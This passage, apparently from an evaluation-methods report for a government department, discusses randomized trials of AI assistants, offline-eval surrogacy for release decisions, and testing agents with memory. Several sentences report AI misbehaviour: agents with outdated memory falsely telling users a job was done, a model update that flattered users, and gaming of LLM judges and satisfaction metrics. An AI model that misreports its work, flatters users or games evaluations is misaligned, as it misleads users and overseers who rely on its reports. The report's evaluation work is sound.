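Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. People may also adopt a tool just as a busy period begins, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. The matching and the checks using tools without AI reduce that bias, but random assignment would have guarded against it more reliably.

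Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this later effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

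Here *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort at the next stage and *Y* is that stage's output. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. All three start at 1. If AI doubles *X* and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by only 21%. Even unlimited code could not raise *Y* by more than 26%.

The department could find the same pattern with drafts, finished notes and notes that a minister uses. If one senior official has to approve every note, doubling the number of drafts may only lengthen the queue for approval. The trial's main outcome should therefore come as late in this chain as the department can measure reliably. Later outcomes are harder to use because more things besides the assistant affect them and a trial needs more notes to detect a difference.

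### A trial of an AI tutor

The result also depends on how people use the system during the trial. For example, a teacher may build an AI tutor into lessons, or students may simply have access to it.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a preregistered trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' trials, lists 24 classrooms in each group. Teachers in the tutor group agreed to use Gemini's Guided Learning, which coaches students through problems, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average student used it for 15 hours, more than the 12 hours requested. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, which Google equates to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

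That gain is less certain than one might expect from the number of students, because students in one classroom share a teacher. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.49. A trial that randomized individual students could have reached that precision with only about 300. The result is significant at the 5% level but does not meet the stricter 0.5% level in the guidelines.

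Because teachers led the use of the tutor, a school cannot infer from the result what students would gain from access alone. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tutor to similar classes and randomize whether teachers led its use. The department should run its trial with the training and working rules it intends to keep. If trainers sit beside the analysts during the trial and leave after release, the result may not last.

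### Are trials too slow for AI?

A trial can take two years or longer from planning to final results, and by then the model it tested may no longer be available, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. METR's experiments support this concern. The estimate for its returning developers went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less in about a year, although selection makes the size of that change uncertain.

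METR's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026) describes a trial that faced this problem. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. A team of four spent more than a year setting up and running the trial, which cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial was still informative. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in their own specialties, yet access to AI had no significant effect on whether novices in the trial completed the three core tasks. This result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts.

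Luca Righetti, who wrote the account, proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test models released in between. Researchers could also run one trial continuously, recruiting new participants as new models appear. Once a team has designed the tasks and recruited people, adding another model costs relatively little. Righetti accepts that this approach works only if developers can withdraw or restrict a model after a bad result, and if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The department's assistant probably meets both conditions, but developers cannot withdraw or restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

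Some of a trial's findings also stay useful after the model is replaced. The biology trial measured how well novices did without AI, which experts had disagreed about, so later trials will have a baseline for comparison. It also found that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, even though photographs might have helped them find mistakes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for rich descriptions of how people work with AI instead of statistical tests. The paper assumes that nobody needs a single yes-or-no answer from the study, but the department does, and closely watching six analysts would not show whether the share of sound notes had risen from 60% to 80%. The department should still keep the chat logs, because they may help it explain a result and judge whether that result will apply to the next model.

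A trial of ordinary office work need not take long. Twenty new analysts who each write four notes a week produce 160 notes in two weeks, just enough to detect that 20-point rise if the department randomizes notes. The department could also make the trial part of the release by giving the assistant to a random half of its analysts first, so only the other half would have to wait.

Shortening a trial does not make slow effects, such as a loss of skill, appear sooner, and by the time they appear, the department may have replaced the model.

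## When can a release decision rest on test scores alone?

The department has to decide whether to release a new version whenever the supplier replaces the model or the department rewrites the assistant's instructions for drafting notes. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (2026), Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify notes that offline tests take hours, while live A/B tests often take days or weeks. Teams that make many changes would therefore like to skip the A/B test and decide from the offline score.

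Whether a release decision can safely rest on test scores alone depends on whether a change in the offline score predicts the change in what users experience, according to Schultzberg (2026) in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. Schultzberg's running example, with invented figures, is an AI agent for customer support. In the offline test, an LLM judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem within company policy. The live outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for seven days without a human taking over or the customer coming back.

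### Four claims about a test

People who call a test valid may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level validity | The judge grades single answers as people do | People and the judge grade the same answers |
| Cross-system validity | The test ranks different systems as people do | Benchmark scores and people's preferences |
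| Unit-level surrogacy | Within one experiment, a change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Across many changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome | A record of past changes with both effects |

A surrogate is an early or inexpensive measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Evaluators usually check whether a score is valid for individual outputs or across systems, but a release decision needs trial-level surrogacy, which means that the change in score between versions predicts the change in the outcome. Suppose an automated judge and human experts agree perfectly that a new version of a customer support agent gives more complete replies. If customers don't read to the end of those replies, the score will rise without any improvement in the resolution rate.

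The developers of a system that explains recommendations to viewers had brought their LLM judge into close agreement with people. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such agreement as necessary but not sufficient for users to benefit. The developers ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members to find out whether the explanations helped. Sessions in which people found something to watch rose by 0.3%.

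Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients in whom the drugs left no detectable tumour went on to have relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet a drug's effect on the share of patients with no detectable tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later events.

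Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why this can happen. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whichever drug they take. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which reduces the difference between the drugs. Briefing notes could show the same pattern. Easy questions lead to high-scoring drafts and satisfied ministers, and analysts work harder on a draft that looks weak. The department could therefore find a strong correlation between scores and outcomes across notes and still gain nothing from a change that raises the scores.

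A surrogate can even improve while the outcome gets worse. Doctors once hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that researchers stopped a trial of two drugs used for this early because patients taking them had 2.5 times the mortality of those on placebo. Bodies that decide which treatments a health system should fund now consider trial-level surrogacy the most important evidence for a surrogate, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*.

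### How noise hides a useful test

To check for trial-level surrogacy, a team needs a record of the gain in the offline score and the gain in the live outcome for each past change. Both gains are estimates, because the test has a limited number of tasks and the experiment has a limited number of users. The errors in these estimates make the relationship between the gains look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation.

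Schultzberg gives the support agent these figures, in percentage points (and in squared points for the variances and the covariance):

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Average true gain in the offline score | 0.5 |
| *b* | Average true gain in the resolution rate | 0.05 |
| *S* | Variance of the true gains in score | 4 |
| *R* | Variance of the true gains in resolution | 0.09 |
| *C* | Covariance of the two true gains | 0.465 |
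| *N* | Variance of the error in a measured gain in score | 1 |
| *M* | Variance of the error in a measured gain in resolution | 0.09 |

For the true gains, the squared correlation (the share of variation explained) is

*C*² / (*S* × *R*) = 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, they add to both variances but leave the covariance alone. A team that simply correlated its measured gains would get

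*C*² / [(*S* + *N*)(*R* + *M*)] = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

It might then give up on a fairly good test. To avoid this, it can estimate the error variances, which any competent analysis of an experiment reports, and subtract them before calculating the correlation.

The correction can also make the estimate too high. If the judge scores the same conversations that supply the live outcome, the two errors will probably be related. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6. Many teams also run live experiments only on changes that did well offline, so their records cover a narrow range of scores. Subtracting the noise can then remove more variation than the record contains, and in one of Schultzberg's examples the estimate comes out as 1.

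### The rule: ship, reject or test

Suppose a new change shows a measured gain of *x* in the offline score. If the true gains follow a bell curve in two dimensions (a bivariate normal distribution), then the true gain in resolution, given *x*, follows an ordinary bell curve. Its mean *m* and variance *v* are

*m* = *b* + [*C* / (*S* + *N*)] (*x* − *a*)

*v* = *R* − *C*² / (*S* + *N*)

For the support agent, each extra point of score predicts 0.465 / 5 = 0.093 more points of resolution. The variance *v* is 0.0468, so the standard deviation is 0.216 points.

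The team now chooses the risk it will accept of shipping a change that does no good or does harm. At 5%, the predicted gain must be at least *z* = 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.356 points. Solving *m* ≥ *z*√*v* for *x* gives the threshold for shipping:

*x* ≥ *a* + (*z*√*v* − *b*)(*S* + *N*) / *C* = 3.79

The team rejects a change when the chance that it would help is at most 5%:

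*x* ≤ *a* − (*z*√*v* + *b*)(*S* + *N*) / *C* = −3.87

Every change between these thresholds goes to a live experiment. Schultzberg calculates that the team would ship 7.1% of changes and reject 2.5% from the score alone, so roughly nine in ten would still need an experiment. If the team accepted a 10% risk, the thresholds would move to 2.94 and −3.02, and it could decide on roughly one change in five from the score.

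A larger offline test would remove only part of the uncertainty. If the score had no measurement error (*N* = 0), the formulas would settle about 19% of changes at the 5% level. The remaining uncertainty comes from the relationship between the score and resolution, since a true squared correlation of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation in resolution unexplained.

The rule is also more cautious than some teams need, because it limits the chance of harm without accounting for its size. A change with a measured gain of 1 point has a 33% chance of being harmful, but its predicted effect on resolution is a gain of about 0.1 points. A team that wanted only the best average result and had no time for experiments would ship it, along with nearly every other change whose score did not fall. The 5% limit makes sense when harm is hard to notice or reverse, or when an experiment is easy to run.

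An experiment also measures the true gain imprecisely. In this example, its standard error is 0.3 points, as large as the standard deviation of the true gains, so one experiment explains 50% of their variation, while the offline score explains 48%. A team could learn more by combining the two than by discarding the score once the live result arrives. Cutting the experiment's standard error to 0.1 points would take nine times as many customers.

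This assumes that the team knows the figures in the table, but in practice it has to estimate them from its record. In simulations of the 5% rule with 200 past changes, an average of 3.0% of the shipped changes were harmful, which is within the limit. But 13% of the simulated records produced a rule that exceeded the limit, and this rose to 20% for records with only 100 changes.

### Which past changes belong in the record

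The rule works only if the new change resembles the old ones. Rewording an instruction and replacing the whole model may both raise the score by 3 points but affect users differently. Schultzberg simulated two such classes of change, with true squared correlations of 0.72 and 0.02. Pooling them gave 0.27, which describes neither. When the team applied a pooled 5% rule to the weaker class, 10.6% of the shipped changes were harmful. A rule fitted to that class alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an experiment.

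The team therefore has to define the class before looking at the correlation. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did something similar when it compared rules for launching changes. It used 123 past A/B tests, chosen because they resembled the tests it expected to run, such as tests of improvements to its recommendation algorithms. A sensible definition can still miss a difference within the class. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five came from an unrecognised group with a weak link between score and outcome, and 26% of shipped changes were harmful under a rule meant to keep that share to 10% or less.

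The relationship between a test score and the outcome it stands in for can also change over time. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced bowel cancer, treatments' effects on how long the disease stayed under control once explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. A later analysis of more trials put the figure at 46%. By then, doctors had more drugs to offer after the disease progressed. GitHub tested 20 candidate models for its programming assistant in live experiments. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that the association between one offline measure and one live measure changed sign from one phase of development to the next. Another offline measure, of unwanted suggestions, seemed to track how often programmers dismissed suggestions. The developers did not claim to have an offline ranking that predicts live performance.

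Some companies report closer links. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's overall scores for proposed strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with live test results, or 0.45 when squared. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared about ten versions of the agent that the digital bank Nubank uses to answer questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline checks had more satisfied customers. The best ones cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by 37 points, while one with very little offline improvement raised satisfaction only slightly.

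The correlation is encouraging, but it supports skipping experiments less strongly than it appears to. The team measured every version against the same old system, which could only look up help pages and transfer customers to staff. The correlation therefore shows that much better versions did better, but it is weaker evidence about whether a small improvement to the latest version would help. The team had also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to staff. That probably does not explain this result, because the share of customers served without staff rose by 29 points.

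### A judge that is less accurate on one version

An LLM judge's mistakes do little harm to the comparison if it makes them at the same rates on both versions. Suppose 63% of the support agent's old replies and 65% of its new ones are good, and the judge passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The judge's errors multiply every difference by the same factor, 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2, and a rule fitted to such scores still works.

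Now suppose the new replies have an unfamiliar style and the judge passes only 87% of the good ones. The shares that pass are

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks would only make the team more certain of the wrong answer. The subtraction that corrects for random noise does not help either, because this error does not average out to zero.

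People can grade replies from both versions to check whether the judge is equally accurate on both, but a difference this small is hard to detect. To detect a drop from 90% to 87% with 80% power, the team would need about 1,770 good replies from each version, according to the sample-size formula for percentages. If the team knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between versions, the true gain could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. A team comparing two quite different models might do better to have people grade the replies directly.

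### What the team can no longer see

Once a team uses the rule, it stops measuring live outcomes for the changes it ships on score alone, which are the changes where it relies most on the relationship between scores and outcomes. Suppose developers learn to produce replies that score well with the judge without helping customers. The largest score gains would then come with no benefit, or with harm, and the team would have no live results showing this. Schultzberg proves that the remaining experiments alone cannot show whether none of the shipped changes are harmful or all of them are.

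In one simulation, a team considers 150 changes per period under a 10% rule. From the seventh period on, true score gains above 2 points bring progressively worse live results. The team keeps shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them are harmful. A statistical alarm based on the remaining live experiments detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is a randomized audit, in which the team runs experiments on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have shipped without one. The sample is random because auditing only suspicious changes would give a distorted picture of the rest. The team then compares the results with the predicted average gain, which is 0.38 points for the support agent under the 10% rule. If the audited changes fall short of the prediction by more than chance would explain, the team goes back to testing every change.

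When the simulated team audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. Harmful releases during the bad periods fell from 59 to 23 per run. The audits don't have to delay releases, because the team can release a change to most users and keep a small random group on the old version. But the simulated team made 19 changes per period and so audited about eight of them, while a team that ships two changes a year would wait a very long time for a warning.

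### An application to 183 headline experiments

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article by showing them to random groups of visitors. After exclusions, the analysis used 183 headline changes, one from each experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

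The corrected squared correlation was 0.023. Noise was not the main reason it was so low, since both effects were measured fairly precisely and an uncorrected estimate would still have been about 68% of the true value. With a 10% risk, the fitted rule required a gain of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100. The method therefore failed safely, because every change went to an experiment.

These experiments don't show that offline tests rarely predict live results. The judge rewarded headlines that gave the point away, but a headline can attract clicks by withholding it. A test of how tempting each headline was might have predicted clicks much better. The experiments covered ten kinds of change, with only 9 to 27 examples of each, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within any one kind. A judge's opinion of a headline is also very different from a check on whether a support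 agent solved a problem.

### First releases and weak outcomes

The department has not yet released an assistant, so it has no record of past changes to one. Its first decision also differs from later ones because it compares the assistant with how analysts work now. One trial would give the department one gain in score and one gain in sound notes, which is not enough to show how closely the two are related.

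The department would also struggle to build a record later. Suppose the true effects of small changes on the share of sound notes have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the department tests each change on 150 notes with the old version and 150 with the new. If about 80% of notes are sound, the standard error of each measured effect is 4.6 points. Even a perfect offline test would then show a squared correlation of only about 0.3 before correcting for this noise, and testing 200 changes would take 60,000 notes. A supplier with many customers is in a better position to build a record. The department could ask it how many past changes it has compared, what kind they were, which live outcome it used, and whether it still audits the changes it ships.

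Replacing the missing users with language models does not solve the problem. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that a randomized experiment identifies the effect of a change by design, but an experiment on simulated responses does so only if certain assumptions hold. These assumptions are hardest to defend when skipping real users would save the most.

Offline scores can still settle some decisions before a first release. If an assistant shows confidential files to analysts without clearance, the department can reject it without predicting anything about ministers' decisions, because the test has measured the fault itself. The department can also use scores to choose which of ten assistants to trial. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends screening changes with offline tests before running live experiments. Only about 12% of the company's A/B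 tests lead it to ship a positive result, so better screening could avoid many experiments. Where a mistake would be easy to reverse, a small first release limits the harm. Nubank, for example, started each version of its agent with 1% of its traffic.

A company with a long record has a different problem, because the outcome it measures in live use may itself be only a proxy for usefulness. Many A/B tests measure clicks, time spent or approval, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well on such measures. An offline test that predicted these measures perfectly would have supported the same release.

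Waiting longer only partly helps. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects after 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusions as the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. But among tests whose 63-day results would have justified a launch, the predictions identified 79% in one analysis and 65% in another. The 63-day outcome was also the same kind of measure as the 14-day one, and neither shows whether viewers were better off.

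Each extra link weakens the prediction. Suppose the squared correlation is 0.6 between the offline score and engagement and 0.25 between engagement and real benefit, and the score predicts benefit only through engagement. The squared correlation between score and benefit is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. With the support agent's other figures unchanged, the 5% rule would require a gain of 9.4 points, which fewer than one change in 10,000 would show. The department can avoid the extra link if its experiments measure sound notes, or the corrections that the minister's office has to make, instead of clicks, although both take longer to collect.

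## How should a system that improves through use be tested?

A test before release measures how well an assistant works at the time, but some assistants improve with use. They store corrections and records of earlier work, then use them in later tasks. An assistant that writes poor notes in its first month might therefore be the better choice over two years. The department needs to know how fast the assistant improves, where the improvement comes from, and whether analysts will use it long enough to benefit.

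### Three sources of improvement

Results can improve because the assistant has stored useful experience, because its developer has updated it, or because its users have become more skilled. If the share of sound notes rises from 60% to 80% in six months, the rise alone does not show which of these happened. The cause matters because the department may lose the stored experience if it changes supplier, whereas a developer's update also reaches new customers. Users' skill may carry over to a rival product, but the department loses it when those users leave.

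The effects of an update are easy to confuse with the effects of users' skill, because people change how they work when a new version arrives. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated the two in an experiment with 1,893 people. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. Each person then made at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to the image generator.

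People with the newer model produced closer matches. To find out why, the researchers ran the descriptions written for the old model through the new one. If *Q* is the average similarity to the target picture, the total gain is the sum of two parts:

model's part = *Q*(new model, old descriptions) − *Q*(old model, old descriptions)

users' part = *Q*(new model, new descriptions) − *Q*(new model, old descriptions)

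The model alone accounted for 51% of the gain, and the other 49% came from people adapting their descriptions to it. When a language model rewrote the descriptions without telling users, the gain shrank by 58%. Both image generators are now old, but the department could use the same method by replaying last year's requests on this year's version. The method suits single requests better than conversations, where a user's second message depends on the first reply.

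Practice with one system may also help. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) compared people who had signed up for its Claude models at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for other factors, such as model and country. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

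Anthropic warns that early users may differ from later ones, and that people who got little from Claude may have left. Departures alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and nobody improves. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second leave within six months, the average success rate among those who remain rises from 70% to nearly 73%.

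### A design that tells them apart

The department can avoid this problem by letting chance decide who gets more practice. It gives the assistant to a random half of its analysts three months before the rest. Once the second half has started, both groups write notes in the same weeks with the same version of the model. For each note, a coin flip decides whether the assistant can use its memory, meaning the experience stored from the first group's work, or must start with an empty one. The department freezes the memory during the comparison so that it stays the same for every note. These are invented results:

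| Analysts | Sound notes, memory off | Sound notes, memory on |
|---|---|---|
| New | 60% | 68% |
| Practised | 66% | 80% |

Memory alone adds 8 points and practice alone adds 6, but together they add 20. The extra 6 points appear only when practised analysts use the memory. It may suit them better because they filled it with their own corrections. Or they may have stopped typing instructions that the assistant remembers, in which case switching the memory off makes them look less skilled than they are. Writing a few warm-up notes without memory would give them time to readjust.

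If the notes were independent, the department could measure the average effect of memory, 11 points, with about 140 notes in each cell of the table. Confirming the extra 6 points would take about 1,830 notes per cell, so the department should treat the 6 points as a guess. It could also measure the effect of the developer's updates by repeating the comparison with the next version.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) defines the contribution of memory in the same way, as performance with the stored experience minus performance after a reset, on matched tasks. It recommends further comparisons because an agent with memory also reads more text and often uses more computing time, and either might improve performance without any learning. Evaluators can therefore compare the agent with one that gets the full record of past work, one that searches a fixed set of documents,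 and one with the same computing budget.

### What to report about a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of use or experience. A single number cannot describe it, because two assistants may start at different levels, improve at different speeds and stop improving at different points. The department should ask for these seven quantities:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
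|---|---|
| Starting level | Success on the first tasks, with an empty memory |
| Rate of gain | Rise in success per task |
| Ceiling | Level at which the curve flattens |
| Retention | Share of an early gain that survives a delay and other work |
| Transfer | Gain on new tasks that have something in common with the old ones |
| Harm from wrong lessons | Extra failures with memory on, in work the assistant could already do |
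| Total value | Value of all the results over the period of use, minus costs |

A set of corrections might raise the department's share of sound pension notes by 12 percentage points at first, but by only 9 points after a month and fifty housing notes. Retention is the share of the first gain that remains, in this case 9/12, or 75%. The department must measure both gains against the same assistant without the corrections, because otherwise an easier batch of questions could be mistaken for good retention.

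An assistant that stays at 70% is better throughout than one that climbs from 30% to 60%, so a high rate of improvement is not enough by itself to recommend a system.

### When a learning assistant pays for itself

Suppose a fixed assistant produces a sound note 70% of the time. A learning assistant begins with an empty memory for each analyst, and after *n* notes its success rate is

*p*(*n*) = 0.85 − 0.30*e*^(−*n*/50)

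It starts at 55% and approaches a ceiling of 85%. It overtakes the fixed assistant when 0.30*e*^(−*n*/50) falls to 0.15, which happens at *n* = 50 ln 2, or about note 35. By then it has produced about 2.3 fewer sound notes, and it still has to make up that loss. Adding up the differences, its total lead after *N* notes is approximately

*D*(*N*) = 0.15*N* − 15(1 − *e*^(−*N*/50))

The lead is negative at first and returns to zero at about *N* = 80. An analyst who stops after 50 notes has 2 fewer sound notes than with the fixed assistant, while one who continues to 200 has about 15 more.

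A short trial could easily lead to the wrong decision. Over the first 20 notes, the learning assistant averages 60% against 70%, so a department that stopped there would reject it. A department that tested only experienced analysts would make the opposite mistake, because it would ignore the early losses.

The choice also depends on how length of stay varies among analysts, not just on the average. If every analyst wrote exactly 60 notes, the learning assistant would produce 1.5 fewer sound notes per analyst. But if analysts averaged 60 notes and had the same chance of leaving after each one, it would produce 0.8 more. About three-quarters of them would leave before note 80 and be worse off, but the few who stayed for hundreds of notes would gain enough to outweigh those losses. With this pattern of departures, the learning assistant breaks even at an average stay of 50 notes. The department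 may still hesitate to choose a system that makes most of its users worse off.

Early errors may also do more harm than later ones, perhaps because analysts don't yet know which of the assistant's claims to check. If an error in the first 35 notes does twice as much harm as a later one, the break-even point moves from note 80 to about note 102. If it does three times as much, the break-even point moves to about note 122. These figures apply only if analysts keep using the assistant, and some would probably give up after a bad first week.

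Sharing a memory among analysts could shorten the early period if lessons from one analyst's work help the others. Ten analysts would reach the eightieth note after writing eight each. But Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* that sharing lessons across different kinds of work can do harm. Their agent repaired faulty programs in 12 rounds and could store a short instruction after each one. They measured total value by mean trajectory utility, which is the average of the scores at the start and after every round.

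An agent that repaired programs scored 0.775 when it stored nothing. Using one stored instruction for every kind of program lowered the score to 0.713, because a rule that helped with one kind made repairs to others worse. When the agent used each instruction only for the kind of program it came from, the score rose to 0.816. In 27 longer trials with the tasks in random order, separate instructions scored 0.063 higher than a shared one and 0.055 higher than no learning. However, the benchmark labelled each program by type, while a request for a briefing note may cover both pensions and housing.

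### How agents store and use experience

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms in which an agent can keep experience: text, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and latent states (the model's internal representations). Text has practical advantages for the department because an agent can add to it without retraining, and people can read, correct or delete it.

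A text memory works in three steps. After a task, the agent picks out something that may help later, such as "this minister wants costs per household". It then combines the new entry with older ones, sometimes merging duplicates or settling conflicts. When a new request arrives, it searches the memory and adds what it finds to the request before writing a response.

For a lesson to help, the agent must keep it, find it, use it and get a better result from using it. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the lesson helps only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that improving one step may not improve the result. For example, a larger memory keeps more lessons but may make the right one harder to find.

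Agents often compress their records into general lessons, which can introduce errors. In one comparison from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its memory reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for one that only added entries and 76.6% for one that kept the raw records. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that short lessons often helped with similar tasks but did harm where they did not apply. Narrowing a lesson's scope could keep the benefit and reduce the harm. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains that a faulty lesson may also shape how the agent does later tasks, and the agent may then draw the same lesson from the records of those tasks.

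A correct lesson can become wrong when the system's environment changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models simple office jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, and then changed how the software worked without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". Agents with experience of the old version kept using the old name, and the calendar saved the meeting with no participants.

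In tests with incomplete documentation, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% of the time with up-to-date experience, and 23% of the time with outdated experience. In 92% of the failures from outdated experience, the agent told the user that the job was done. The department would therefore need to check the results rather than rely on the agent's report, especially after changing a database or a costing rule.

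Testing each lesson before storing it can limit the harm. Cheng and colleagues show that updates improve performance on average when

*πaG* > (1 − *π*)*bL*

Here *π* is the share of proposed lessons that are good, *G* is the average gain from a good one and *L* is the average loss from a bad one. The test accepts a share *a* of the good lessons and *b* of the bad ones. If a good lesson adds 2 points and a bad one subtracts 4, an agent that stores everything improves only if more than two-thirds of its lessons are good. With a test that accepts 80% of the good lessons and 20% of the bad ones, it improves if more than one-third are good.

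### Three tests of learning

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents can build on earlier work in professional jobs. More than 50 experts wrote 120 series of assignments, called ladders, each with five levels. In one ladder, a chip design team asks what upgrading an old processor core would involve, then assigns related work, ending with a list of known faults for customers. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed. The agent works through all the ladders in a fixed order and can keep its memory throughout.

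The best of 17 systems, Anthropic's agent software Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. In a second run, agents that failed were told the general area of the problem and could try again. The same system then passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 ladders (23.3%). The second run took 59 hours of working time instead of 33 and cost $721 instead of $411.

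These scores do not separate learning from ability, because the researchers did not run the agents with memory reset before each ladder. They say this run would be needed to measure what the agents gained from earlier ladders. The second run also combined feedback with an extra attempt, and the extra attempt alone might have helped the agents.

The scores at successive levels can't serve as a learning curve either. When the best system passed one level of a ladder, it passed the next 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the time, in order of level. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the assignments change from level to level, the number of requirements grows, and only ladders that have gone well so far remain.

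Grading errors may have lowered the scores. An agent must meet every requirement to pass a level, and a level averages about 27 requirements. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one requirement on more than half the levels. The errors probably cluster on a few difficult requirements, which would affect fewer levels, but a grader that is accurate on individual requirements can still fail good work.

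Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, do include a comparison without memory. They wrote 20 text games with rules that a model could not have learned in training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Agents play each game five or ten times, and the learning gain is their average score in the last two or three rounds minus their average in the first two or three. The table compares agents that forgot each round with agents that kept complete records, on a scale where 100 is the reference score:

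| Model and memory | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, no memory | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3, complete records | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, complete records | 48.2 | +11.4 |

The agents did not improve without memory, so their gains with memory are good evidence of learning. The benchmark's main ranking of 11 models does not include a no-memory comparison for each model, although the unfamiliar rules make prior knowledge a less likely explanation for the gains. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score in that ranking (61.0). Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain (25.2) but averaged only 51.1, so a department choosing by gain would have picked the less successful model.

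To measure transfer, Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout of half the games between rounds but kept the rules the same. They compared the results with those from repeating an identical game. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per round when the game stayed the same and 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points, respectively. Some agents had remembered the position of the menu item that worked but not why it worked, so they chose the same position after the menu changed.

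The best human players peaked at 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the highest-scoring model in the main ranking. But the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 students in each game by peak score, so luck probably raised the human figure.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested an agent on something closer to office work. It handled 97 banking requests from a simulated customer, four times each. Every version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. One version had no memory, while the others could store lessons, either after hearing only whether they had succeeded or after seeing the correct actions for each request they had failed.

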